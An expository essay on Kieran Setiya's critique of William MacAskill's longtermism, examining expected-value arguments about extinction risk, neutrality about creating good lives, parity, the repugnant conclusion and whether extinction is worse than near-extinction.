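# Kieran Setiya on longtermism and how much human extinction matters

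## The longtermist case for preventing extinction, and what Setiya disputes

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. The word dates from 2017, and *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025) still defines it in roughly those terms. The Scottish philosopher William MacAskill brought the view to a wide public in August 2022 with his book *What We Owe the Future*. He is a leading figure in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to work out how best to help others.

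Kieran Setiya, a professor of philosophy at MIT, reviewed the book that month in *Boston Review*. He had already written about the morality of creating people in *The Ethics of Existence* (Setiya 2014), which considers a prospective parent who learns that any child conceived in the next two months will have a serious disability but also a good and happy life. In the review, *The New Moral Mathematics*, he asks whether the world is better for having more good lives in it. MacAskill thinks it is, but Setiya thinks it isn't. Setiya also thinks that much of the case for putting extinction risk above other causes depends on the answer.

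MacAskill starts from three premises: future people count, there could be a great many of them, and we can make their lives go better. He supports the first with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Plant (2023) retells in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*. A hiker thinks of dropping a shard of glass, knowing that a child may later cut herself on it. Whether the child comes along next week or a century from now seems to make no difference to whether the hiker should care. Setiya does not dispute premises like these, and remarks that most people who worry about climate change would accept them. He is struck by the conclusion MacAskill draws from them, that we should try to ensure that "future civilization will be big."

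The premises alone don't establish that preventing extinction is a priority. Plant points out that philosophers matter, there could be many of them, and we can make their lives go better, yet nobody would infer from this that helping philosophers is a key moral priority. A longtermist also needs a way to weigh uncertain outcomes against each other and a view about what makes one population better than another.

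### The arithmetic of extinction

The usual way to weigh uncertain outcomes is by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The philosopher Katie Steele (2022), in *Longtermism*, compares a 1 percent chance of helping a trillion future people with the certainty of helping a billion people today. One percent of a trillion is 10 billion, so the gamble has ten times the expected value, even though it will very probably help nobody. Steele notes that to many people, choosing it looks like gambling with lives.

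The simplest view of populations that produces the longtermist result is the total view, on which one population is better than another if the sum of its members' lifetime well-being is greater. Adding a person whose well-being is above zero raises the sum, whether or not anyone else gains. On this view, extinction is much worse than the deaths of the people alive when it happens, because it also prevents the well-being of everyone who would have lived afterwards.

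In Setiya's example, humanity survives for another million years, about the lifespan of a typical mammalian species, at a tenth of its present population, or 800 million people at a time. If each life lasts about a century, that makes 10,000 successive populations, or 8 trillion people, a thousand for every person now alive. Now suppose you can either save a million lives today or cut the probability of premature extinction by 0.0001 percentage points, which is one in a million. The expected gain from the cut is 8 million lives, so a utilitarian, who thinks morality requires us to maximise expected total well-being, must choose it and let the million die. On these figures, the two options would save equal numbers of lives in expectation if the cut were one in eight million.

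The calculation assumes that if humanity avoids extinction now, it will survive for the whole million years. If another catastrophe would probably wipe out humanity a century later, the gain is far smaller. The calculation also assumes that the future lives would be good on balance.

Setiya's 8 trillion is modest by longtermist standards. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill defend the bolder thesis that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what we do today. As Thornley's *Summary* of their paper explains, ten billion lives a century for the billion years that Earth stays habitable makes 10¹⁷ lives, and even a 0.1 percent chance of lasting that long gives 100 trillion in expectation. Once they allow for the chance of space settlement or digital minds, Greaves and MacAskill take 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) as a reasonable minimum.

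They then look at what reducing the risk would cost. On one estimate, $1.2 billion spent on detecting the remaining large asteroids would lower the chance of extinction this century by 1 in 300 billion. On another, $250 billion spent on strengthening health systems against pandemics would lower it by about 1 in 2.2 million. The best charities working on present-day problems save about 0.025 lives per $100. The last row of the table gives the results Thornley reports, and the other rows apply the same calculation to the smaller populations.

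| Expected future lives | Extra lives per $100, asteroid detection | Extra lives per $100, pandemic preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| 8 trillion | 0.000002 | 0.0015 |
| 100 trillion | 0.00003 | 0.018 |
| A trillion trillion | 300,000 | 200 million |

With 8 trillion future people, both programmes are less cost-effective than charities that save lives now, asteroid detection by a factor of about ten thousand. With 100 trillion, pandemic preparedness nearly matches those charities. The programmes come out far ahead only with the largest population, which depends on space settlement or digital minds. The inputs are very rough, and the calculations omit everyone whom better health systems would save from pandemics that don't cause extinction. Still, they suggest that future lives swamp present ones in Setiya's example in good part because he stipulates a trade of a million lives for a one-in-a-million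 reduction in extinction risk. At the costs in the table, the future population would have to be far larger than his to produce the same result.

The same accounting makes disasters that stop short of extinction seem far less bad than extinction itself. For Setiya, the most alarming thing about MacAskill's approach "is how little he is alarmed." According to a study MacAskill commissioned, society would probably survive even a nuclear war that killed 99 percent of humanity, so the trillions of future people would still get to exist. Such a war would kill 7.92 billion people. On the total view, killing the remaining 80 million as well would be about a thousand times worse, because the 8 trillion future people would then never exist. According to City Journal, Setiya himself holds that it is natural to think the 99 percent catastrophe almost as bad as extinction.

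### Why rejecting utilitarianism is not enough

One might hope to avoid the longtermist conclusion by rejecting utilitarianism, which has other well-known problems. Setiya notes that utilitarians cannot give more weight to the people they love than to strangers, and that they must approve of killing a million people if doing so would cut extinction risk by one in a million and have no other bad effects.

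But Setiya grants that effective altruists need not be utilitarians, and that their altruism can respect other people's rights. The arithmetic still applies to their charitable giving. Someone who has decided to give away a tenth of their income still has to decide where it goes, and choosing pandemic prevention over malaria nets violates nobody's rights. Greaves and MacAskill argue similarly. In Thornley's account, they hold that we should take an action when its effects are much better than those of the alternatives, it requires comparatively little personal sacrifice and it breaches no serious moral constraint. They think donations to prevent pandemics meet these conditions. A critic who accepts that principle, and accepts that such donations do far more good than others, has little basis for objecting on grounds of rights or personal sacrifice. Setiya therefore disputes the claim about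 how much good they do.

Pointing out that the total view is extreme doesn't help much either, because MacAskill himself stops slightly short of it. Plant explains that MacAskill's uncertainty about which theory of population ethics is correct leads him to a critical-level view. On this kind of view, a new person with well-being *wᵢ* adds *wᵢ* − *c* to the value of the world, where *c* is some threshold, instead of the full *wᵢ*. MacAskill's threshold is low but above zero, and Plant regards the result as practically identical to the total view.

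In Setiya's example, reducing extinction risk still comes out ahead even if the threshold, *c*, cancels most of the value of an ordinary good life. If the average future life has a well-being of 1, and each life saved today also counts as a full 1, the cut in extinction risk is worth 8 million × (1 − *c*). That is more than the value of saving a million lives today until *c* reaches 0.875.

In *Puzzles for Everyone*, the philosopher Richard Chappell accuses Setiya of setting up a false choice between total utilitarianism and the view that creating happy lives has no positive value, when MacAskill's longtermism is much weaker than total utilitarianism. Chappell is right that there are positions in between, and some might reduce the totals more than a critical level does, such as the view that extra lives add less and less value as the population grows. But MacAskill's weaker view makes almost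 no difference to the totals, and Setiya has good reason to challenge the assumption it shares with the total view, that a sufficiently good extra life makes the world better.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

Much of the appeal of longtermism comes from moving quickly between three claims:

- Future people matter: harm to someone born in three centuries' time is as bad as the same harm to someone alive today.
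- It is good, other things equal, that more people with good lives exist.
- Preventing extinction should come before almost everything else.

The longtermist case moves from the claim that future people matter to the claim that it is good for there to be more of them, and this step is easy to miss. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, argue from an enormous expected population and the principle that the moral importance of an event does not depend on when it happens. The example of the hiker's shard of glass supports that principle, since the child will bleed whatever century she lives in, but it doesn't show whether it would have been a loss if the child had never been born. Plant thinks "hypothetical people count" would have been a more accurate premise for MacAskill, and suspects that readers would have been slower to agree to it.

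Setiya accepts that future people matter, and suggests that even those who reject utilitarianism should care about the fate of strangers who do not yet exist. But he denies that it is good in itself for more of them to exist. He thinks adding a person with a good enough life makes the world neither better nor worse, so he resists the conclusion that preventing extinction should come first. Steele agrees that the case for that conclusion depends largely on this point, since if a history with more good lives is better, other things equal, that clearly raises the stakes of preventing extinction.

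The claims are separable in other ways too. Someone could think that extra good lives improve the world and still give money to malaria charities because extinction risk is too expensive to reduce, as the upper rows of the table would suggest. Someone else could put extinction first without valuing extra lives, because extinction would kill everybody now alive. So if Setiya is right, his denial removes a very important argument for prioritizing extinction risk, but there might be other reasons to prioritize it.

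Thornley notes that if we care about improving people's lives but not about creating more good lives, extinction would not be so bad. We could still try to prevent a far future full of bad lives, and Greaves and MacAskill think this is enough to support strong longtermism.

### Which people count

Setiya holds a person-affecting view, on which what matters is how outcomes affect particular people, not how many good lives there are. On a narrow version of this view, only people who exist now count, while on a wider one, so does anyone who will ever exist, including people born thousands of years from now.

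The example of the hiker's broken glass shows how the narrow and wider views differ. If the child will be born in fifty years, then on the narrow view the hiker has no reason to pick up the shard for her sake, while on the wider view the reason is the same as if she were walking up the path now. The views differ in the same way over nuclear waste and climate change. On both views, a person who never exists loses nothing by not existing, so the missing 8 trillion people don't count in weighing how bad extinction would be.

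Setiya's closing lines fit the wider version. He wants us to improve the lives of "those who will exist," or to attend to how the worse off among them will fare, and not to worry about "the number of good lives there will be." Steele quotes the passage in a handout for a talk, *Neutrality and Longtermism*, alongside the philosopher Jan Narveson's 1973 dictum that it is morally good to make people happy but morally neutral to make happy people.

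The phrase "those who will exist" is complicated because our choices help determine who they are. In Plant's example, Bob will be born if a policy is adopted, and Angela will be born if it isn't. Even if Bob's life goes better than Angela's would have, the policy hasn't made anyone's life better than it would otherwise have been. This is the non-identity problem, and the parent in Setiya's 2014 paper faces a small-scale version of it, since waiting two months means having a different child. Read strictly, a concern for how particular people fare would give us little reason to prefer a future in which different people exist and live better lives. Setiya probably means something looser, that we should want the lives of future people to go well whoever they turn out to be. On that reading, he can still be concerned about the climate of the twenty-third century while attaching no value to how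 many people are there to enjoy it.

If adding extra lives has no value, the 8 trillion people who might follow no longer count in favor of a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk. The cut would save, in expectation, 8,000 of the 8 billion people now alive, while the alternative would save a million. Setiya therefore concludes that small risks of extinction do not swamp our ethical calculations.

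## Setiya's argument that extra good lives do not make the world better

Philosophers use the name "neutrality" for Setiya's view about adding people whose lives are good enough, and Narveson's dictum about making happy people is its well-known slogan. The Oxford philosopher John Broome defined it more exactly as the claim that, when a person is added to the population, "her addition has no positive or negative value in itself" (quoted in Rabinowicz 2009). Broome found the intuition very attractive but eventually gave it up. Rabinowicz tries to rescue it in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*.

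The words "in itself" exclude the person's effects on everyone else. A new child may delight her parents or grow up to cure a disease, and a believer in neutrality can count those benefits in full. But the believer denies that the child's own well-being counts in favour of creating her.

Neutrality has limits, since almost everyone thinks that creating someone whose life is nothing but agony would make the world worse. Broome therefore speaks of a neutral range, the levels of well-being at which an extra person makes the world neither better nor worse. In the version Steele (2022) describes in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, the range starts at zero, where a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it, and has no upper end. Setiya's phrase "good enough" might put the bottom of the range a little higher. He needs the upper end to be very high or absent, because many longtermists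 hope that future people will live far better than we do. If such lives fell above the range, a future full of them would still be worth a great deal.

MacAskill finds it odd to hold that creating a life of suffering is bad but creating a flourishing one isn't good. According to *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, he thinks any good argument that the first is bad would also support the view that the second is good. But at least one argument doesn't. Steele points to work by Johann Frick and Jacob Nebel, on which we have reason to give people well-being only if there are people to receive it. Similarly, you have a reason to keep any promise you make, but no reason to make promises just so that you can keep them. If you create a miserable person, you create a claim to well-being that goes unmet, but if you create nobody, there is no claim to meet.

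Setiya objects to the total view because it implies the repugnant conclusion, which Parfit described in 1984. Suppose that in one world ten billion people have superb lives, with a well-being of 100 each, for a total of one trillion. In another, twenty trillion people have lives barely worth living, with a well-being of 0.1 each. Their total is two trillion, so their world is better on the total view. Parfit called the first world A and the second Z. If neutrality is right, the larger number of people in Z is no reason to think it better.

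### MacAskill's migraine argument

MacAskill's main argument against neutrality concerns a couple who are thinking of having a child. As Wolfendale (2022) retells it in *practical reasoning*, the mother has a vitamin deficiency, and a child conceived too soon will suffer from migraines. If the couple wait, they will have a different child, without migraines. They could also have no child at all. The argument then goes as follows:

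1. Having no child is exactly as good as having the child with migraines, by neutrality.
2. Having no child is exactly as good as having the healthy child, also by neutrality.
3. If two outcomes are each exactly as good as a third, they are exactly as good as each other.
4. So having the child with migraines is exactly as good as having the healthy child.

The conclusion is false, because having the healthy child is clearly better. Since step 3 looks undeniable, MacAskill concludes that neutrality is false.

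Wolfendale calls this a "truly, characteristically bad argument." Setiya also rejects it, and he directs his reply at the first two steps. He says neutrality means that having a child with a good enough life is on a par with having no child, not that the two outcomes are equally good whatever the child's life is like.

Setiya compares this to a choice between careers. Being a philosopher is on a par with being a poet, in that neither is better, but it doesn't follow that being a philosopher is equally good at any salary. A slightly higher salary would make the philosopher's job better than it was, yet it may still be no better than being a poet. If the two careers had been exactly equal, even a small raise would have made philosophy better, so they weren't equal. The migraine case works in the same way. The childless life corresponds to being a poet, and the absence of migraines corresponds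 to the raise.

The idea of parity comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. As Chang explains in *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion* (2022), parity is a fourth way for two things to compare, alongside being better, worse or equally good. Two things on a par are still comparable, unlike two things with no basis for comparison. Parity also doesn't carry over from pair to pair as equality does, so both versions of the philosopher's job can be on a par with poetry even though one is better than the other.

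Setiya's argument does not require him to give up transitivity, the principle that if one thing is better than a second, and the second better than a third, then the first is better than the third. Some philosophers, including Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin, do give it up to avoid the repugnant conclusion. In Setiya's case, having the healthy child is better than having the other child, and having no child is on a par with both. This is consistent with transitivity because only in the first comparison is one outcome better than the other.

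Rabinowicz made this reply before Setiya did, showing that if more than one level of well-being is neutral, neutrality cannot mean equal goodness. In Steele's example, two people have well-being levels of 2 and 3, and a third person joins them at either 4 or 5. Both additions are neutral, but the world where she has 5 is better than the world where she has 4, so the two worlds can't both be exactly as good as the original. Steele reports general agreement with Broome on this point. MacAskill's argument therefore works only against a version of neutrality that serious defenders of neutrality don't hold, so Setiya is right to dismiss it.

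### Does parity make sense here?

Neutrality could survive one argument and still be false, and Broome has other objections. One is that the appeal to something like parity looks ad hoc. Without some explanation, he says, it "seems a fudge." In the usual examples, different kinds of value conflict. Jean-Paul Sartre's student has to choose between fighting for his country and staying with his mother, and no common scale seems to measure patriotism against love. The choice between philosophy and poetry is a little like this too. But a world with one more happy person seems to offer more of the same kind of value, so it is hard to see where the conflict lies.

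Rabinowicz answers with a general account of value. One thing is better than another if we ought to prefer it, and two things are equally good if we ought to be indifferent between them. That leaves room for cases in which we may prefer either. For population, the idea is that you may prefer either the world with an extra happy person or the world without her. This gives parity a clear meaning even where no values conflict, but it doesn't explain why the preference should be optional in this case. Someone who sides with MacAskill will say that it isn't optional, because we ought to prefer the world with the extra happy person.

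Broome also worries about the edges of the neutral range. Nobody can say exactly how good a life has to be to count as good enough. So for a life near the bottom edge, it is indeterminate whether adding it makes the world worse, although it definitely doesn't make the world better. Broome thinks this combination is impossible because, on his principle, if it is indeterminate whether *x* is better than *y*, it must also be indeterminate whether *y* is better than *x*.

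Erik Carlson, whose reply Rabinowicz adopts, offers a counterexample to Broome's principle. Two philosophers are equally good except that one is the better speaker, and it is indeterminate whether rhetorical skill is part of being a good philosopher. It is then indeterminate whether the better speaker is the better philosopher, but the other is definitely not better. Broome's principle therefore seems false, so a fuzzy boundary is not a serious problem for neutrality. Broome thinks the most serious objection to neutrality is a different one, greediness, and this objection matters most for extinction.

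Parity also affects how much support Setiya can draw from the repugnant conclusion. Parfit reached Z through a long series of worlds, each with many more people than the one before and slightly less well-being per person. Each step looks like an improvement, so by transitivity Z is better than A. Chang replies that in some stretch of the series each new world is only on a par with the one before it, so it doesn't follow that Z is better than A.

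Chang's solution doesn't require neutrality, and she goes along with Parfit's assumption that adding more lives of a given quality adds more goodness. So a philosopher can avoid the repugnant conclusion and still hold that it would be good to have more people with excellent lives. The repugnant conclusion is a reason to doubt the total view, but it gives little reason to prefer neutrality to the positions between the two.

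### Welcoming people who already exist

Neutrality can sound cold, since few parents think their children's existence makes no difference to the world. Setiya agrees that such indifference would be wrong. In a passage that City Journal quotes, he writes, "Once someone is born, you should welcome their existence as a good thing." But he denies that you should therefore have seen the prospect of their existence as an improvement in the world. City Journal's reviewer asks how adding something good, with nothing bad alongside it, could fail to be an improvement.

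One answer draws on Rabinowicz's distinction between what is good for a person and what makes the world better. He accepts that a good life is better for the person living it than never existing would have been, but whether the world is better for containing that life is a further question. On this reading, parents welcome their daughter for her own sake, but before she was conceived, there was nobody for whose sake they could have wanted her to exist.

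Setiya's 2014 paper gives this some support. Suppose you are the prospective parent in that paper, and you don't wait the two months. Your child's disability brings hardships she would rather not have faced, but she is happy and doesn't regret existing. It would be strange for you to regret her existence, even if you think you should have waited. The case makes it plausible that you can be right to welcome someone's existence afterwards without having had most reason to create them.

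The support is limited, however, because in this case you will have the same number of children whatever you decide. You would be glad of whichever child you had, so your future gladness can't settle which to have. In the review, Setiya considers the choice between having a child and having none. Only one of those options leads to a child you will welcome, and a critic can say that this makes it the better one. To resist, Setiya has to hold that our reasons for welcoming people depend on their already existing. That view is reasonable, but it is close to the one he set out to defend.

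### Chappell's objections

Chappell complains in *Puzzles for Everyone* that Setiya points out the drawback of the total view but mentions none of the drawbacks of neutrality. His first example is that, if neutrality is true, the prospect of a future utopia is no better than the prospect of a lifeless rock.

A defender of neutrality can reply that the wishes of existing people count. Most of us want there to be people after us. We have children, plant trees and contribute to sciences that will take centuries to develop, and much of this would lose its point if humanity were about to end. So for people like us, a flourishing future is better than a lifeless one. But this makes the value of utopia depend on what the present generation happens to want. If the last generation were content to be the last, this reply would no longer work, but Chappell thinks utopia would still be better than a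 lifeless rock.

Setiya might question whether there is any standpoint from which to make that comparison. He holds that morality is made for us and "rests on our common humanity," as City Journal quotes him, and he may see no need to rank worlds as a god would before creating anyone. Chang also calls the idea of a god's-eye ranking highly controversial, and prefers to ask which world is better in a particular respect, such as social well-being or justice. Still, many people will find it hard to believe that there is no reason to prefer utopia to the rock, and this seems to be the most serious problem with Setiya's view.

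Chappell next argues that if future lives are neutral, a good enough party for the people who already exist could more than make up for an extinction that prevented all later lives. He suggests that anyone who doesn't find this so bad imagine that Cleopatra had made that choice two thousand years ago.

On Setiya's understanding of neutrality, this doesn't quite follow. Compare three worlds:

- **Party:** existing people enjoy the party, and nobody comes after them.
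- **Future:** there is no party, and billions of people go on to have wonderful lives.
- **Both:** existing people enjoy the party, and the same billions have lives that are good but much less wonderful.

Both differs from Party only by added good lives, so the two are on a par. Future is better than Both, because the same people exist in each and the billions gain far more than the partygoers lose. If Party were better than Future, it would also be better than Both. It isn't, so Party is not better than Future. Future isn't better than Party either. If it were, a world with both the party and the wonderful lives would be better still, and so better than Party. But that world differs from Party only by added good lives, so it too is on a par with Party.

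Parity therefore weakens Chappell's objection without removing it. The party doesn't outweigh the loss of the future, but nothing about the value of the outcomes makes it wrong to choose the party. Setiya also may not be entitled to appeal to parity, because his closing advice, to care about those who will exist and not about their number, seems to recommend the party.

The example of Cleopatra ending the human race is less effective than it looks. We imagine her taking something from us because we are here to picture the loss. If she had done it, we would never have existed, so nobody would have been deprived of anything. Chappell points out that we are glad to exist, but people can be glad of their own lives without thinking that the world had to contain them, just as, on Setiya's view, parents can welcome a child they had no duty to create.

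Chappell also argues that neutrality doesn't solve the problem that led Setiya to it. The argument starts with world A, the ten billion people at 100, and adds a hundred trillion people at 1. By neutrality, the enlarged world is on a par with A. Well-being in the enlarged world is then redistributed and increased so that everyone has 2. Total well-being nearly doubles and inequality disappears, so on most views the result is better than the enlarged world. If A were better than the result, it would also be better than the enlarged world, but it is only on a par with that world. So anyone who accepts neutrality and agrees that the change is an improvement must say that a world much like Z is no worse than utopia.

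Setiya could reject that step on the grounds that ten billion people lose almost everything so that others can each gain very little. The step is harder to reject if the choice concerns the distant future and different people will exist in each world, because then nobody loses.

Chappell wants a theory on which utopia is better than both Z and the barren rock. The total view implies only that utopia is better than the rock, and neutrality implies neither. He notes that a narrower neutral range, covering mediocre lives but not superb ones, would allow that utopia is better than the rock but would still put it on a par with Z. To get both results, he looks to views on which extra lives count for less as the population grows, or on which excellence has special weight.

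These alternatives also have problems. In *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, Thornley argues that views with a single threshold, like MacAskill's, lead to certain repugnant and "sadistic" conclusions. If the threshold is 10, for example, adding thirty people with a well-being of 9 lowers the value of the world by 30, while adding one miserable person with a well-being of −10 lowers it by only 20. On such a view, it would be better to add the miserable person than to add thirty people whose lives are good.

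Finally, Chappell considers a single life. Nobody is neutral about extra wonderful years. If having them were merely on a par with not having them, an early death would do you no harm. Yet the repugnant conclusion has a counterpart here. A life made up of an enormous number of drab, barely pleasant moments could contain more total well-being than a century in utopia, and most of us would still choose the century. Neutrality can't explain that choice, so something else must, and Chappell suggests that the same thing could also explain why A is better than Z.

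This doesn't refute neutrality about creating people. Someone who dies young loses the years she would have had, while someone who is never conceived loses nothing, so it is reasonable to treat the two differently. But Chappell is right that it weakens Setiya's case. If we need another way to weigh quality against quantity anyway, the repugnant conclusion gives us little reason to adopt neutrality. Setiya then has to rely on the intuition itself, that there is nothing wrong with a world for having fewer happy people in it.

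A more radical response is to reject Chappell's assumption that any complete moral theory must rank populations of every size and quality. We can judge particular worlds that someone has described in detail without believing in a single ranking of all populations, and the paradoxes of population ethics arise only if there is such a ranking. Chappell replies that gaps in a theory aren't solutions, and that any way of filling them in will probably look just as bad.

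Setiya only has to cast doubt on one premise of the longtermist argument, so he doesn't need a complete theory. But he does have to make some comparisons between populations. To defend his view of the 99 percent catastrophe, he has to say something about what the world would lose if nobody came after us.

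## What neutrality implies about human extinction

At the end of his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compared three outcomes: world peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Peace is clearly the best of these and extinction the worst. Parfit guessed that most people would see a bigger difference between peace and the 99 percent war than between the two wars. But he believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater," as The New York Review of Books quotes him.

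Setiya uses the same comparison in his review and sides with the majority. If we count only deaths, the step from peace to the 99 percent war (7.92 billion deaths) is 99 times as large as the step from that war to extinction (80 million). The second step is larger only if we also count people who would otherwise have been born. It would take 7.84 billion of them to close the gap, or about a century's worth at today's population. With Setiya's 8 trillion future people, the second step would still be larger if each person never born counted for a thousandth as much as a death.

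This assumes that the survivors of the 99 percent war would rebuild. If they probably wouldn't, we would lose most of the future too, and a longtermist would think the war nearly as bad as extinction. Setiya suspects that MacAskill is too optimistic about what humanity can survive. In a passage that Belshaw reproduces, he contrasts MacAskill's claim that most regions could still grow crops after fifteen degrees of warming with the journalist Mark Lynas's warning that six degrees would kill most marine life. Setiya's main objection doesn't depend on this factual dispute.

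If neutrality is right, the absence of trillions of future people is not a loss in itself, and Parfit's reason for thinking extinction so much worse no longer holds. Steele argues that neutrality also implies something Setiya would not welcome, that peace may not be better than extinction at all.

### Greediness

Her argument builds on what Broome calls greediness, the problem that adding neutral lives can cancel gains or losses to the people who already exist. Steele illustrates it with an example from Rabinowicz, in which the numbers are levels of well-being.

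| World | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3 | 4 | never exists |
| E | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| F | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| G | 3 | 3 | never exists |

E is the same as D except for one extra person with a good enough life, so neutrality implies that D and E are on a par. It also implies that F and G are on a par, for the same reason. F seems better than E, since it contains the same three people with more total well-being, shared equally.

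From D to F, the second person falls from 4 to 3, and a third person comes into existence. If D were better than F, it would also be better than E, because F is better than E. But D and E are on a par, so D isn't better than F, which means the extra life has cancelled the second person's loss.

Gains can disappear in the same way. The change from G to E raises the second person from 3 to 4 and adds a third person at 1. If E were better than G, then F would be better than G too. But F and G are on a par, so the change from G to E is not an improvement, even though one person gains and nobody loses.

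Broome thinks this makes neutrality useless for problems like climate change. Warming will probably change how many people ever live, and he expects the neutrality of that change to cancel the harm, so we would have to call warming "probably not bad, but neutral." Steele thinks he overstates the problem. If we compare populations of the same size by their total well-being, extra lives can cancel a loss only when they contain enough well-being to make up for it. A modest number of extra people could not cancel serious harm to billions.

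In Setiya's own example, however, there are enough extra people. You can save a million lives now or make a cut in extinction risk that is worth 8 million future lives in expectation. To keep things simple, suppose the 8 million are certain. Compare three worlds:

- **Rescue:** you save the million, and the 8 million never exist.
- **Crowded rescue:** you save the million, and the 8 million exist with lives only just good enough to be neutral.
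- **Future:** the million die, and the 8 million have fully good lives.

Rescue and Crowded rescue are on a par. Future has the same people as Crowded rescue and much more total well-being, so on Steele's assumption it is better than Crowded rescue. If Rescue were better than Future, it would also be better than Crowded rescue, which it isn't. So Rescue is not better than Future.

Future isn't better than Rescue either, so Setiya is right that the cut in risk doesn't oblige us to let a million people die. But neutrality on its own doesn't show that we should save them. Steele writes in the abstract of her talk that gains in the number of future lives can offset terrible losses to present people even if they can't outweigh them.

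### Is peace better than extinction?

Steele's most striking application is to Parfit's comparison. Setiya starts from the thought that most of us rank peace above the 99 percent war and the war above extinction. Steele argues that under neutrality peace and extinction are "plausibly incommensurable," meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. The reasoning is easiest to follow with an invented world, Sacrifice, and with years of good life as the measure of well-being:

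- **Extinction:** everyone now alive dies at 40, and nobody comes after them.
- **Peace:** everyone now alive lives to 80, and so do 8 trillion later people.
- **Sacrifice:** everyone now alive dies at 40, but the same 8 trillion later people live to 120.

If future people matter as much as we do, Sacrifice seems better than Peace, because a thousand people gain forty years for each person who loses forty. But Sacrifice differs from Extinction only in adding good lives, so neutrality puts those two on a par. If Peace were better than Extinction, Sacrifice would be too, which contradicts neutrality. So Peace isn't better than Extinction. The argument holds even though nobody could actually bring Sacrifice about.

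The argument requires a neutral range that extends to very good lives. Steele's chapter "Longtermism and Neutrality about More Lives," in the 2025 collection edited by Greaves and colleagues, uses a version of neutrality with no upper limit. In the sentence quoted in *Neutrality about Longtermism and Danaë's Additions*, it covers any being with positive welfare. Setiya could set a limit, but then the trillions of good future lives that longtermists appeal to would again count as a reason to prevent extinction.

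He does better to stop ranking worlds and ask what we have reason to do. If Frick is right that our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence, then the 8 billion people alive now, who exist whatever we choose, each have a claim to the extra years that peace would bring. The trillions who would exist only under peace have no claim to be created, and they would have no unmet claims if they were created with good lives. So all of these reasons favour peace, and they also favour saving the million people in Setiya's example.

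This reply fits Setiya's closing advice about whom we should care about. But it may make what we ought to choose depend on which other options we have, since the options determine whose existence is already settled. A more serious problem is that a future with 8 trillion people would almost certainly include many with miserable lives, whose claims would go unmet. As far as future people are concerned, then, we would have a reason to let humanity end and no reason to keep it going.

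Longtermists have to worry about misery too, but they can weigh happiness against it. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that Parfit thought our descendants might make the future very good, and comments that "might" falls well short of "will." On the conditional view, even a future that is very good on balance would not be enough, so Setiya needs some other reason to want humanity to continue.

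### The human story

He offered one in December 2022, in a talk to Long Now Boston, a group that promotes long-term thinking. According to the group's summary, *Longtermism at the Crossroads* (2022), he said that the size of the future population doesn't matter in itself, and that we should care about the continuation of the human story. He added that "mere survival is not enough, for we have unfinished business." By this he meant that the world is still unjust, there is much we don't know, and people have yet to create and love as fully as they could.

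This gives Setiya an answer to Steele. Neutrality applies only when two worlds are alike apart from the extra lives. The human story continues in Sacrifice but stops in Extinction, so the two worlds differ in something else that matters. Sacrifice and Peace can therefore both be better than Extinction. But the story's continuation has to matter a good deal, because two things can be on a par even when one has a slight advantage.

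The appeal to unfinished business also improves on the reply that extinction is bad because people now alive want humanity to go on. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, whose lectures Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* discusses, argues that knowing humanity would soon disappear would threaten our ability to find anything else worthwhile. But that reason depends on our attitudes, and unfinished business doesn't seem to. If the last generation were content to stop while the world was still full of injustice, they would leave the same work undone.

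Two thought experiments help show what this reason covers. In Larry Temkin's, a pill would give everyone now alive a wonderful life of 120 years, but humanity would end with them. Most people think it would be terrible to take it. Setiya can agree, since the story would break off in the middle. The second comes from Bramble (2023), who shares Setiya's doubts about the value of extra lives, in *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism*. Far in the future, people have achieved utopia and have nothing left to discover or accomplish. They unanimously decide to have no children, and humanity ends. Bramble sees nothing to regret in this. Setiya's reason would no longer apply, so he would have to agree with Bramble or find another reason for regret. Anyone who prefers utopia to a lifeless rock, as Chappell does, will think that something valuable has been lost.

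Bramble thinks we recoil from Temkin's pill because extinction is extraordinarily sad, and we mistake its sadness for badness beyond the harm to the last generation. He compares extinction to throwing out a dead woman's treasured possessions when she has no surviving friends or family, which he thinks is sad but makes nothing worse. The comparison seems weaker for extinction in an unjust world, because it would end the work of repairing injustice. That looks like a failure as well as a sad event, and Setiya can reasonably count it as bad.

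It is harder to say how bad extinction would be. In his 2022 book *Life Is Hard*, Setiya suggests that human life as a whole has meaning only if humanity eventually achieves justice. If he is right, extinction now would be a disaster for the meaning of everything people have done so far, but survival under permanent injustice would be no better in that respect. Helena de Bres, reviewing the book in the Los Angeles Review of Books, doesn't see why justice should be the one good that could give our existence meaning. She prefers to find meaning in many smaller things, such as art, science and raising children. On her view, much of what makes human life meaningful is already secure, whether or not the species lasts.

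Setiya's judgement about Parfit's comparison also limits the weight he can give to the human story. Suppose its continuation is worth as much as saving some number of lives. He judges the step from the 99 percent war to extinction to be smaller than the step from peace to that war, so the number must be below 7.84 billion. A one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk would then gain less than 7,840 lives' worth of value from the story, on top of the 8,000 present lives it saves in expectation. To match the alternative of saving a million lives, the story would have to be worth about 992 billion lives, more than a hundred times the present population. Setiya would probably dislike measuring the story's value in lives, but he can't value it enough to match the million and also keep his view of the 99 percent war.

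The story also doesn't become more valuable with every extra century of survival, as a sum of lives does. Building a just world may take a few hundred years, or a few thousand, and the reason to finish that work isn't obviously a reason to survive for the next million years.

### Common humanity and AI successors

Setiya also writes in his review that morality rests on our common humanity, "which AI cannot share." The remark is part of an argument about the source of morality. City Journal connects it to a dispute between philosophers who think morality is inherently tied to human beings and those who think moral facts exist prior to us. Readers can only infer what it implies about whether AI systems could have good lives or whether it would be bad for them to replace us.

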